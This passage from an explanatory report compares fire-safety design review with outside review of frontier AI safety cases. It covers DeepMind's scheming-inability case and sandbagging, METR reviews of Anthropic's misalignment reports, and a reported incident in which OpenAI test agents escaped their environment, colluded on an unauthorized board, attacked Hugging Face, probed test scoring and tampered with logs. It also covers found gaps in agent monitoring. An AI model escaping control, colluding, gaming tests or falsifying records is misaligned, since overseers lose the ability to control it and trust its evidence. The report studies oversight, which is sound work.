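|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Individuals who write fire safety strategies | Firms or individuals who audit AI companies' compliance |
| Education | Accredited degree or equivalent | None required |
| Supervised practice | Set period under a registered engineer | None required |
| Test of competence | Regulator reviews evidence | Auditor vouches for its own team |
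| Conduct | Enforceable code | Independence rules in the law |
| Removal | By the regulator | By the agency, after notice and a chance to put things right |

New Zealand's lists of fire engineers were much like this register, with engineers reporting on themselves, and Meacham heard that the lists were not working. California's register is stronger because the agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, for example by sending an unqualified team. But the audit report goes to the company that ordered it, and the law does not require anyone to send the agency a copy. The agency will learn of bad work mostly from complaints, and it will then need people who can recognize bad work.

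Licensed accountants can rely on their own profession's rules about independence, competence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates those who break the law. AI auditing can therefore use a mature disciplinary system, but the auditors may still lack the technical knowledge, since qualifying as an accountant doesn't involve learning how to test a language model. Germany has stricter requirements for the people who check fire designs. Official inspectors there need a university degree, usually at least five years' experience, and proof of their knowledge.

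The agency can fill some of these gaps, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, and it has until 2029 to decide on them. When the bill was before the Senate, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed it, objected that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards for conducting audits and no robust framework for auditors' conduct. The final law partly addresses conduct. On method, it requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that such standards may be lacking. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the law as a first step, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to audit against.

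### What an AI licence could examine

If California or the European AI Office wanted a real licence for people who sign or review AI safety cases, it could examine them on the parts of the necessary knowledge that are settled enough. These include the statistics of a zero score and the other checks a careful reader can make on a Model Report. An examiner could write a fake report with a dozen planted faults, such as a stage of the attack that no test covers, and count how many each candidate finds. Most of the answers would still be right in five years.

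Skill at getting a model to show what it can do is harder to examine, but it can be done. An examiner could train a model to hide an ability and see whether the candidate can bring it out within a week. The examiner would know the right answer, as in an examination about beams, which is rarely the case with a new frontier model. Passing would show that the candidate can find abilities hidden on purpose by the methods examiners use. It would be weaker evidence that the candidate can find abilities nobody knows are there, but still better evidence than a 500-word description.

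Other questions have no agreed answer to mark against, such as how low the virus score must be before release is acceptable, or how closely planning a harmless procedure resembles planning an attack. Two good examiners could give the same answer different marks, and a candidate would pass by agreeing with whichever one was marking. Fire engineers had this problem when Spinardi doubted their readiness, and they at least had decades of fire tests to refer to. Introducing a full licence for AI now would risk making entry depend on agreement with the current opinions of a small group, many of whom work or have worked for the developers. It could also keep out a virologist or statistician whose training in another field helps them see a mistake.

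The supervised practice would also be awkward, because most people who could supervise a beginner work for the developers. Future reviewers would spend their first years working for the companies whose safety cases they would later judge. They would learn a lot there, but they would also pick up those companies' habits.

It is also unclear who should sign a Model Report, which covers even more specialisms than a complex fire design. Separate licences for each risk would make sense, but someone would then have to answer for the whole report. The British panel gives that task to the fire engineer, who is supposed to bring together the work of the architect, the structural engineer and others. The AI equivalent would have to understand each specialist's section well enough to notice when two sections relied on the same untested filter.

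Any licence would have to expire quickly, because testing methods change with each generation of models. Retesting everyone every year or two would be expensive for a profession of thousands, but it seems affordable for a few hundred people.

Discipline is the weakest part of licensing for fire engineers, but it could work better in AI, where users soon expose many mistakes. A disciplinary body could compare each signed claim with what users later got the model to do, and a tester who signed four safety cases a year would soon have a track record. This would work for an ability such as finding software flaws, since researchers like to publish their findings, but it would work badly for weapons, since anyone who succeeded would have strong reasons to hide it.

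A regulator could require signatures from testers before anyone has agreed on an examination for licensing them. The AI Office could ask for a named tester's signature on each main claim in a Model Report, in addition to the managers' confirmation. The tester would owe a duty to the public and could be removed from a register for signing something they knew to be wrong. This would not make testers more competent, but a similar requirement would have given Boeing's engineers, who knew about the ten-second simulator result, a reason of their own to mention it.

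## Third-party peer review of building designs

A licence shows that an engineer was competent when last checked, while third-party peer review examines the design itself. Qualified people who had no part in the design, and who do not work for its author, go through the argument and tell the authority whether they believe it. A council officer who can't judge the market hall's fire growth rate can then get advice from someone who can. The reviewer only advises, whereas a private inspector takes over the authority's job.

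Peer review is common in the United States, where officials may have no engineering background, according to *Fire Protection/Safety Engineers Roundtable Discussion*, ICC's summary of a conversation among specialists. Massachusetts requires an outside review whenever a fire design departs from the prescriptive rules, and Singapore requires one for performance-based fire designs.

### From trigger to decision

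The Society of Fire Protection Engineers says the 2020 edition of its peer review guide covers how to start, scope, carry out and report on a review. The authority usually asks for the review because it wants a second opinion on whether the design is likely to meet its objectives, according to *Fire Protection Engineers Seek Comments on Guide for Peer Review*, a notice from NRMCA, a concrete industry body. The Unified Facilities Criteria's *Fire Protection Engineering for Facilities* (2016) makes much of this binding for US military buildings.

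On a military base, an engineer needs permission to attempt a performance-based design. The service's fire protection engineer will consider one only for an existing building that can't feasibly follow the prescriptive rules, or for a new building that no such rules cover. Every performance-based design then gets a technical review. If the reviewing authority isn't qualified to do this, it must tell the designer to send the design to a qualified third party. An outside review therefore depends on the authority recognizing and admitting that it isn't qualified. Massachusetts avoids this problem by requiring an outside reviewer regardless of how much the local official knows.

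The military's reviewer needs the same minimum qualifications as the designer, much as Meacham proposed for complex designs in Scotland. The designer must also have experience with the particular engineering tools.

The written scope of a review can decide its result. A council could ask the market hall's reviewer to question the choice of fires and run a separate smoke model, or it could ask only whether the calculations are correct. Under the narrower scope, an honest and able reviewer could report that the calculations are correct without questioning the choice of fires. ACEC's *Guidelines for Performing Project Specific Peer Reviews on Structural Projects*, from a trade body for American engineering firms, advises settling the goals, the amount of work, the documents, the schedule, the fee and how to resolve differences before the review starts.

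The reviewer then needs the calculations and the material they are based on. Under the military's rules, the designer must document every method and source, may not use proprietary data, and must give the reviewer any technical reference on request. If a method can't account for a factor, the designer must show how much the result depends on it. The market hall's reviewer would also want the smoke model's input file.

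The reviewer sends comments, and the designer answers them or changes the design. Florida's rules for unusual bridges, which NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) describes, require a table of every comment and reply when the plans are 90 percent complete. The designer must resolve any open comments before submitting the final plans. The military lets a designer revise a design that fails, but the designer may not lower the agreed goals or level of performance. More analysis or new data can justify different criteria. The market hall's engineer could not respond to a bad result by simply asking for a smaller safety margin.

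At the end of the review, the military's reviewer writes a "Review Brief" that sets out what the reviewer checked, how the design compares with each goal, why the reviewer would accept or reject it, and any concerns about the designer's general approach. An official who can't follow the calculations can still learn a lot from this brief, much more than from a letter that says the design complies.

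The authority still has to decide whether to approve a design after an outside review. A military fire protection engineer, for example, remains responsible for approving the final design, whatever the reviewer recommends. This arrangement works best when the person who decides is also a specialist, as that engineer is. A council officer who hires a reviewer has the same duty but lacks the engineer's knowledge. In Massachusetts, the local official can't approve an engineered fire design. If the reviewer agrees with the design, the owner applies to a state appeals board, which has the final say.

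The Unified Facilities Criteria also require a yearly "Warrant of Fitness" to confirm that the building still matches the design the reviewer saw. A similar rule for the market hall would give someone a regular chance to notice the furniture fairs.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

The building's owner often chooses and pays the peer reviewer. A model code quoted in ICC's *Performance Based Design Shouldn't Need to be a Gamble* makes the owner responsible for retaining a reviewer when the building official requires one, subject to the official's approval. Massachusetts and Singapore also have the owner hire the reviewer. This costs a small town nothing, and the owner has good reason to find someone quickly. But owners also have reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, just as builders have reason to prefer a lenient inspector, and the official's veto probably keeps out only unqualified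 reviewers.

The owner's reviewer can still do a good job if other people see the work. In Massachusetts, the reviewer reports in writing to the building official and must list every departure from the prescriptive rules. Meacham writes in a study for the Scottish Government that the Massachusetts process "seems to run smoothly", though this is an impression, not a count of mistakes found.

If the authority hires the reviewer and bills the developer, the reviewer's next job depends on the authority rather than the developer. This is a better incentive if the authority wants a thorough review. But the authority may instead want the building finished, especially if it is the owner, as Kensington and Chelsea council was of Grenfell Tower. An authority with little technical knowledge may also choose the cheapest bidder because it can compare only prices. A reviewer with nothing to lose from delay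 may raise too many objections, and the developer will pay for the time spent on them.

Germany has a third arrangement, in which the state examines reviewers, lists them and sets their fees. Each federal state has its own rules. In Bavaria, the *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern, 2007) requires a checking engineer for structures to have an engineering degree, ten years of relevant experience and evidence of above-average ability. The examining committee can set written and oral tests, which a candidate may retake only twice. Checking engineers may not review a project that they, their staff or their business partners have already worked on.

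For certain special buildings, these engineers check the structural calculations on behalf of the building authority, according to BayernPortal, the state's information site. North Rhine-Westphalia's authorities can also hand such checks to state-recognized engineers, according to FIM Portal's *Test engineers for structural analysis Recognition*.

Bavaria's fee depends on the value of the building and the difficulty of the structure, and reviewers may not offer a discount. For checking the calculations for a €5 million building, a reviewer earns €29,350 if the structure is of average difficulty and €48,920 if it is in the hardest class, which includes difficult structures of new kinds. If a complex structure needs its own computer model for comparison, the reviewer can add up to three-quarters of the basic fee. Reviewers are paid extra, by the hour, for checking how the structure will stand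 up at each stage of construction.

These rules stop reviewers from winning jobs by promising to do less work, but a reviewer on a fixed fee can still earn more per hour by doing less once hired. To discourage this, Bavaria requires reviewers to submit a list of their jobs every year, and they can lose their recognition for serious or repeated breaches of duty.

Fire designs get a weaker version of the system. In Bavaria, the owner, not the authority, commissions the fire reviewer, so the reviewer has some reason to please the owner. The state limits this pressure in several ways. The committee that examines candidates should include a firefighter and someone from the property insurance business, who both see what happens when fire precautions fail. Owners may not give fire reviewers instructions. The fee covers the time a trained specialist would normally need, at a rate tied to a senior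 official's salary, and a reviewer who gives a discount risks a fine of up to €500,000.

The most useful rule requires a reviewer who can't certify the design to tell the building authority at once, so an owner who is refused can't quietly try another reviewer. Places that let owners choose their reviewer could easily copy this rule, and it costs almost nothing.

### New Zealand's small market

New Zealand uses peer review widely, but when Meacham described the system in 2018, hardly anyone controlled it, and neither reviewers nor designers needed qualifications. People in the trade told Meacham that bad practitioners were harming the peer review process.

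The shortage of engineers causes a separate problem, which better qualifications alone would not fix. Meacham's study for the Scottish Government warns of "overly friendly" relationships when the designer on one project becomes the reviewer on the next. Suppose that ten firms handle all of a country's complex fire designs, 20 a year, and that owners pick designers and reviewers at random. If firm A reviews firm B's design today, the chance that B will review at least one of A's designs over the next five years is

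1 − (89/90)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67 percent

because each of the next 100 designs has a one in 90 chance of pairing the two firms that way round. With 40 firms the chance would be only 6 percent. A and B don't need to make a deal. A only has to remember, while deciding whether to object to a generous growth rate, that it used the same rate last month. In practice the odds are probably worse, since owners ask their designers to recommend someone.

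Competing firms that review each other's designs have a reason to keep to small comments, because a firm that embarrasses a rival can expect the same treatment later. That could keep them from being strict, even if they enjoy finding each other's mistakes.

The audit of 25 fire engineering reports sent to New Zealand's fire service found that in about 40 percent of cases the investigation behind the design was unsatisfactory or the analysis was not rigorous enough. Only one report included an agreed brief. Meacham doesn't say how many of these designs had been peer reviewed, so the audit doesn't show how often reviewers missed such problems.

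Meacham recommends requiring proper qualifications and having enough qualified engineers to keep design and review separate. A small country can't train dozens of specialists quickly, but it could send some designs abroad for review. An engineer in Sydney could review an Auckland design, since smoke behaves the same way in both cities, and would be less likely to need a favour from the designer.

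### The Florida bridge review

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge for Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami and killed six people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made serious errors at a joint where a diagonal support met the deck, underestimating the load on the joint and overestimating its strength.

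This bridge design was an easier test of peer review than a fire design in several ways. Florida licenses its structural engineers, and they agree on far more than fire engineers do. The state required an independent review because the bridge type was unusual, and under the state's manual the reviewer had to verify the design with different software and methods, not just check the designer's calculations.

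FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016, the state's transportation department told FIGG to use an outside firm, a cost FIGG had not included in its price. Three firms bid $110,000, $85,000 and $63,000. The highest bidder, Louis Berger, warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

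Louis Berger built its own computer model of the finished bridge and calculated the forces in its main members. It did not analyse the joints, and it did not analyse the stages of construction, although the applicable standards required that. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested checking the joints but that the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer". The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract, so the agreed scope was still broader than the review Louis Berger carried out. Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met the requirements.

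Louis Berger was also unqualified for the job under state rules. In 2013 the department had rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the necessary experience. But the department's website wrongly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the department did not check its own records when the signed certificates arrived. The department had also let FIGG submit the 90 percent plans for the main structure without the reviewer's comments.

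The NTSB named FIGG's errors as the probable cause of the collapse and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the state's manual had explicitly required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. The manual called for a "comprehensive, thorough" review and listed ten subjects, but joints were not among them. Naming a calculation makes it harder to skip than a general demand for thoroughness does, because a reviewer who omits it must leave a visible gap or lie.

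The review also stopped too early. In the days before the collapse, cracks at the faulty joint became more than 40 times wider than engineers often consider acceptable. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods in the diagonal support, and the bridge fell while a crew was doing so. FIGG regarded the work as a return to an earlier condition, not a change to the design, so nobody outside the firm reviewed it. The NTSB disagreed and said the work needed an independent review.

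In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that every organization involved seemed to have assumed the bridge was all right because the designer said so. Something similar happened at Grenfell Tower, where each party relied on someone else to check the wall.

The bridge shows how a review can fail but not how often reviews do, because investigators don't write reports on bridges that stay up after a reviewer finds a mistake. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) reports that, in many designers' experience, reviewers mostly do mandatory reviews professionally, with checklists, and are much less careful with voluntary ones. The magazine calls this evidence anecdotal, and the Florida review failed even though it was mandatory.

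### Can a non-expert judge the reviewer?

An official who knew nothing about concrete could have caught much of what went wrong in Florida. The official could have asked for the reviewer's qualification letter, asked why the fee had dropped by 45 percent while the work stayed the same, and compared a list of the calculations with the contract. The NTSB has since recommended that Florida demand the letter before it accepts a reviewer's certificate. Officials should also ask every reviewer to write down what they did not check. Louis Berger's engineer gave investigators a fairly clear account of this after the collapse.

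A review that covers everything on the list but does it badly is harder to detect. The market hall's reviewer might send 40 sensible comments about door widths and signs and never mention the growth rate. The council would see a busy reviewer and a designer who had answered every point.

One way to detect this is to give some designs to two reviewers who don't see each other's comments. Suppose one finds eight real errors, the other finds ten, and five are the same. The second reviewer caught five of the first one's eight errors, or about 63 percent. If the second reviewer catches the same share of all errors, the design contains about 16. Together they found 13, so about three remain. An official can do this sum without understanding any of the errors, though somebody has to confirm that they are real. But the method assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If both learned at the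 same firm that a medium fire is normal, neither will object to it, and the estimate will be too low.

An official can often settle a dispute without knowing who is right. Suppose the designer says that a fire in the hall would grow at a medium rate and the reviewer says fast. The council can ask the designer to run the calculation at both rates. If the hall passes both times, the council doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. In the worked example the hall passes only with the medium fire, so the council could approve it on condition that nobody exhibits foam furniture, which someone would have to enforce, or ask for sprinklers and a new calculation.

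A designer who thinks a 20 percent margin is enough and a reviewer who wants 50 percent may agree on every fact about smoke and differ only on how much risk visitors should bear. That is not a technical question, and the council is better suited to decide it than either engineer. The council should not leave the decision to the reviewer just because it involves equations.

The remaining disputes are real disagreements about facts that change the result, and the council can't avoid them by attaching conditions to its approval. For example, the experts may disagree about whether a computer model is reliable for a hall of this shape. The council can ask a third expert, but in a small field that expert may well have worked with one of the other two. Or it can refuse approval until the designer has convinced the reviewer. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to build, which is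 right for a safety case, but it also gives the reviewer a veto.

Reviewers with a veto can make some methods very hard to use. In Japan, approved bodies evaluate the most complex fire designs with help from the country's most senior fire researchers, who tend to be conservative. According to Meacham, it is reportedly very difficult to get a design approved there if it relies on a detailed computer model of air flow, because it is so hard to show that such a model is valid. Arup used such a model for Stansted.

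## Outside review of AI safety cases

Since 2025, outside experts have reviewed several AI safety cases much as a peer reviewer examines a fire design. No law required these reviews. Google DeepMind had published its safety case, while Anthropic invited reviewers and kept some control over what they could publish.

### A review with little help from the developer

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Broadly, DeepMind argues that a scheming model would have to be very good at hiding its actions and understand its own situation, and that Gemini fell short in tests.

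*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a team of six examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four months of one person's time in total. The team knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

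Each member first read the document alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not follow whoever spoke first. The team then worked out for itself how the model might cause harm. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the model.

The review's most damaging finding concerns DeepMind's premise that normal supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. DeepMind reasoned that a model under similar supervision would need the same skill at hiding. When the reviewers looked for evidence, they found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found counterexamples, disasters that didn't require anyone to be good at hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight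 Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

The examples are good, but they don't settle the matter because the safety case never defines "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as something that would significantly harm humanity, and by that standard CrowdStrike might not count either. The two sides could agree on every fact about both incidents and still disagree about whether the incidents refute the argument. A fire engineer and a council are supposed to agree on such definitions in the brief, before any calculations are done.

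The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the conclusion that Gemini did not reliably show great stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the conclusion that it lacked the ability in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.

Two team members tried to weigh the results more formally, by asking how much likelier they would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They published no numbers because the inputs were too subjective, and an invented example explains why that matters. Suppose a reviewer starts out undecided, at 50 percent, and a model without the dangerous ability would fail the tests 95 percent of the time. If a model with the ability would also fail 30 percent of the time, because the tests were poor or it was sandbagging, then seeing the model fail raises the reviewer's confidence to

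0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76 percent

If a capable model would fail 60 percent of the time, the reviewer reaches only 61 percent confidence. Nobody knows which figure is right, and repeating the same tests won't reveal it.

The published document left out much of what the reviewers needed. They couldn't tell who at Google would use the model, what supervision it would be under, or whether "the model" included extra tools and long-term memory. They did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis, if it had one. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. That seems harsh if it was research, but a regulator would have to apply that standard.

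So the team spent a good part of its four months reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had. The reviewers write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They lacked information more than expertise, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could have saved them much of the work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had much better access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low, though not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR thought the exercise went well, but warned that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game them.

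Later reviews led to revisions, as peer review of a building design should. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by a newer Claude model, and Anthropic sent a revised version within weeks. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

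Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals Anthropic did not intend. The report argues that the models probably can't do much in secret, that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and thinks it very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any misalignment that remains. Unlike DeepMind's safety case, the report therefore relies on more than limits on what the models can do.

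Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

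METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A reviewer who could answer only yes or no would have had to say yes, and the public would have learned little. The reason matters because limited ability becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve. If METR is right, Anthropic can't reuse the argument for a much more capable model without better evidence about the model's goals or stronger monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence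 suggested, so a regulator who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about it.

### Redacted evidence about the pace of research

METR's next project gave it more access to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks. The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

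Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

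METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, and other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An official who saw only the estimate of two would not know how much it depended on METR's judgement.

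The team could also compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed a number noticeably below two.

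In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on what it expected from future models. Whether or not the review influenced the filing, investors and officials could compare the company's view with that of an outside reviewer who had seen the data.

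Readers of METR's report couldn't see most of the data. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, since every competitor would be interested in a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

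Readers can see from the table how much they have to take on trust, but they can't use it to check anything. A regulator doesn't have to accept that limit. The European AI Office already receives developers' reports largely unredacted, so it could ask for the reviewer's full report on the same terms without revealing anything to competitors.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the review. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The Florida bridge reviewer, by contrast, disclosed the gap in its review only after the bridge collapsed. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

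### Investigating OpenAI with OpenAI's help

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis was an accident investigation rather than a review of a safety case, but it raised a problem that reviewers of safety cases will also face.

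Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI without pay, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

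Three people reading one message every ten seconds would each have needed 65 hours to read all the messages, or nearly 11 hours a day with no breaks, so they needed an AI model to help. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used a model from the same family as the attackers and about $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI.

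The free credits almost certainly cost more than six days of three people's time. An investigator who could not afford them would have depended on OpenAI's generosity to do the work, and might hesitate to annoy the company before the next investigation. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring the developer to supply the computing power, so that investigators would not have to rely on favours.

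The choice of model is harder to fix. A model may overlook the same things as its relatives, and it might also be lenient towards them. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, though the developer may not want its confidential records going to a competitor's system. (Anthropic's August report includes a review of the company's risk assessment by Claude, its own model, which is interesting but not outside review.)

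People can also check the AI reader by hand. If they read a random sample of 300 messages that the model labeled harmless and find none that are harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the messages with that label are harmful. But 1 percent of 70,000 is still 700 messages, and the one that explains the whole attack could be among them.

The evidence was also unreliable. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs and that OpenAI had decided which week was in scope. Unlike a sofa in a fire test, a capable AI system may be able to alter the records reviewers use, so they have to find out which ones it could have changed before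 relying on them.

In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood looked for ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. A reviewer who finds a fault should be able to check the repair, but under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides whether that happens.

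### What the new rules ask for

Lawmakers have started to make outside review routine. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, instead sets up a scheme that is voluntary for developers. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must certify independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies qualified to assess the risks of AI systems. A developer that uses an IVO may pay it the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. IVO certification should mean more than a place on AB 1405's register of auditors.

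The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could meet that wording with an evaluator who runs one set of tests on one model and never looks at the rest of the safety case.

An "audit" can also mean either checking whether the developer did what its own framework promised or judging whether the safety case is sound. In the virus test described earlier, the developer treated any score below 50 out of 200 as acceptable, and the model scored 36. The first kind of audit would check whether the model did score below 50, while the second would judge whether a score below 50 should count as acceptable.

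| | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the safety case sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Did it assess every risk on its list? | Is the likeliest attacker on the list? |
| Tests | Did it run the tests it had promised? | Would a model that failed them be harmless? |
| Elicitation | Did the testers spend the promised time? | Could a better team have scored 70? |
| Pass mark | Was the score below 50? | Should the mark have been 30? |
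| Monitoring | Was it switched on? | Would it catch a model that was trying to hide? |

The first job is much easier. A careful auditor with the developer's records can do most of it without having tested a model, and two auditors should usually agree. It is worth doing because companies do break promises, and a published framework means little if nobody checks. But Schwab's objection to New York's law also applies, because a developer with a weak framework can pass every year.

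The second job needs people like those who reviewed the DeepMind and Anthropic documents, and their answers will be less clear-cut. METR concluded, roughly, that the August report was probably right, but for reasons that won't last. A company could have followed its framework exactly and still received that verdict.

A regulator that wants the second kind of audit has to ask for it, because an auditor paid a fixed price will otherwise tend to do the first. The regulator could list the questions in the right-hand column and require a written answer to each, including "I could not tell". It should also require the auditor to state at the top of the report which kind of audit it did. Otherwise the words "independently audited" could give a model's customers the same false comfort that Exova's involvement gave at Grenfell Tower.

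### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for this. The scale is useful, although several of the contributors have some interest in there being more audits because they work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models.

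At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the highest level reached in practice at the start of 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and examines how the company as a whole manages risk. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

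The third and fourth levels rely on progressively fewer assumptions. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is yet technically or organizationally feasible, so they call for research and trial audits.

The virus test roughly illustrates what the levels might mean in practice. Suppose the developer ran the test six times and reported only the lowest score. A first-level auditor would read the report, perhaps repeat the test, and probably never hear of the other five runs. A second-level auditor could interview the testers and ask for the computing records, which might show all six runs. A determined company could still coach the testers and delete the records. To rule that out, a fourth-level auditor would need proof that the records were complete, for example from hardware that logs every large computation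 and that the company can't alter.

METR's access to staff and data in its work on Anthropic's research pace looks like the second level on this scale, though the work covered one question and Anthropic dropped part of it. The DeepMind review doesn't really fit the scale because the reviewers had only a public document, but they still found serious problems. A low level limits what an auditor can confirm more than what it can refute, so a problem found at the first level deserves as much attention as one found at the second.

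Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and an extra check after any big change. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to choose their own measures, not just confirm the company's, because even a very high level of assurance that a model scored 36 is of little use if the test was too easy to fail.

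### When developers choose their auditors

In most of these arrangements, the developer picks the people who check it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

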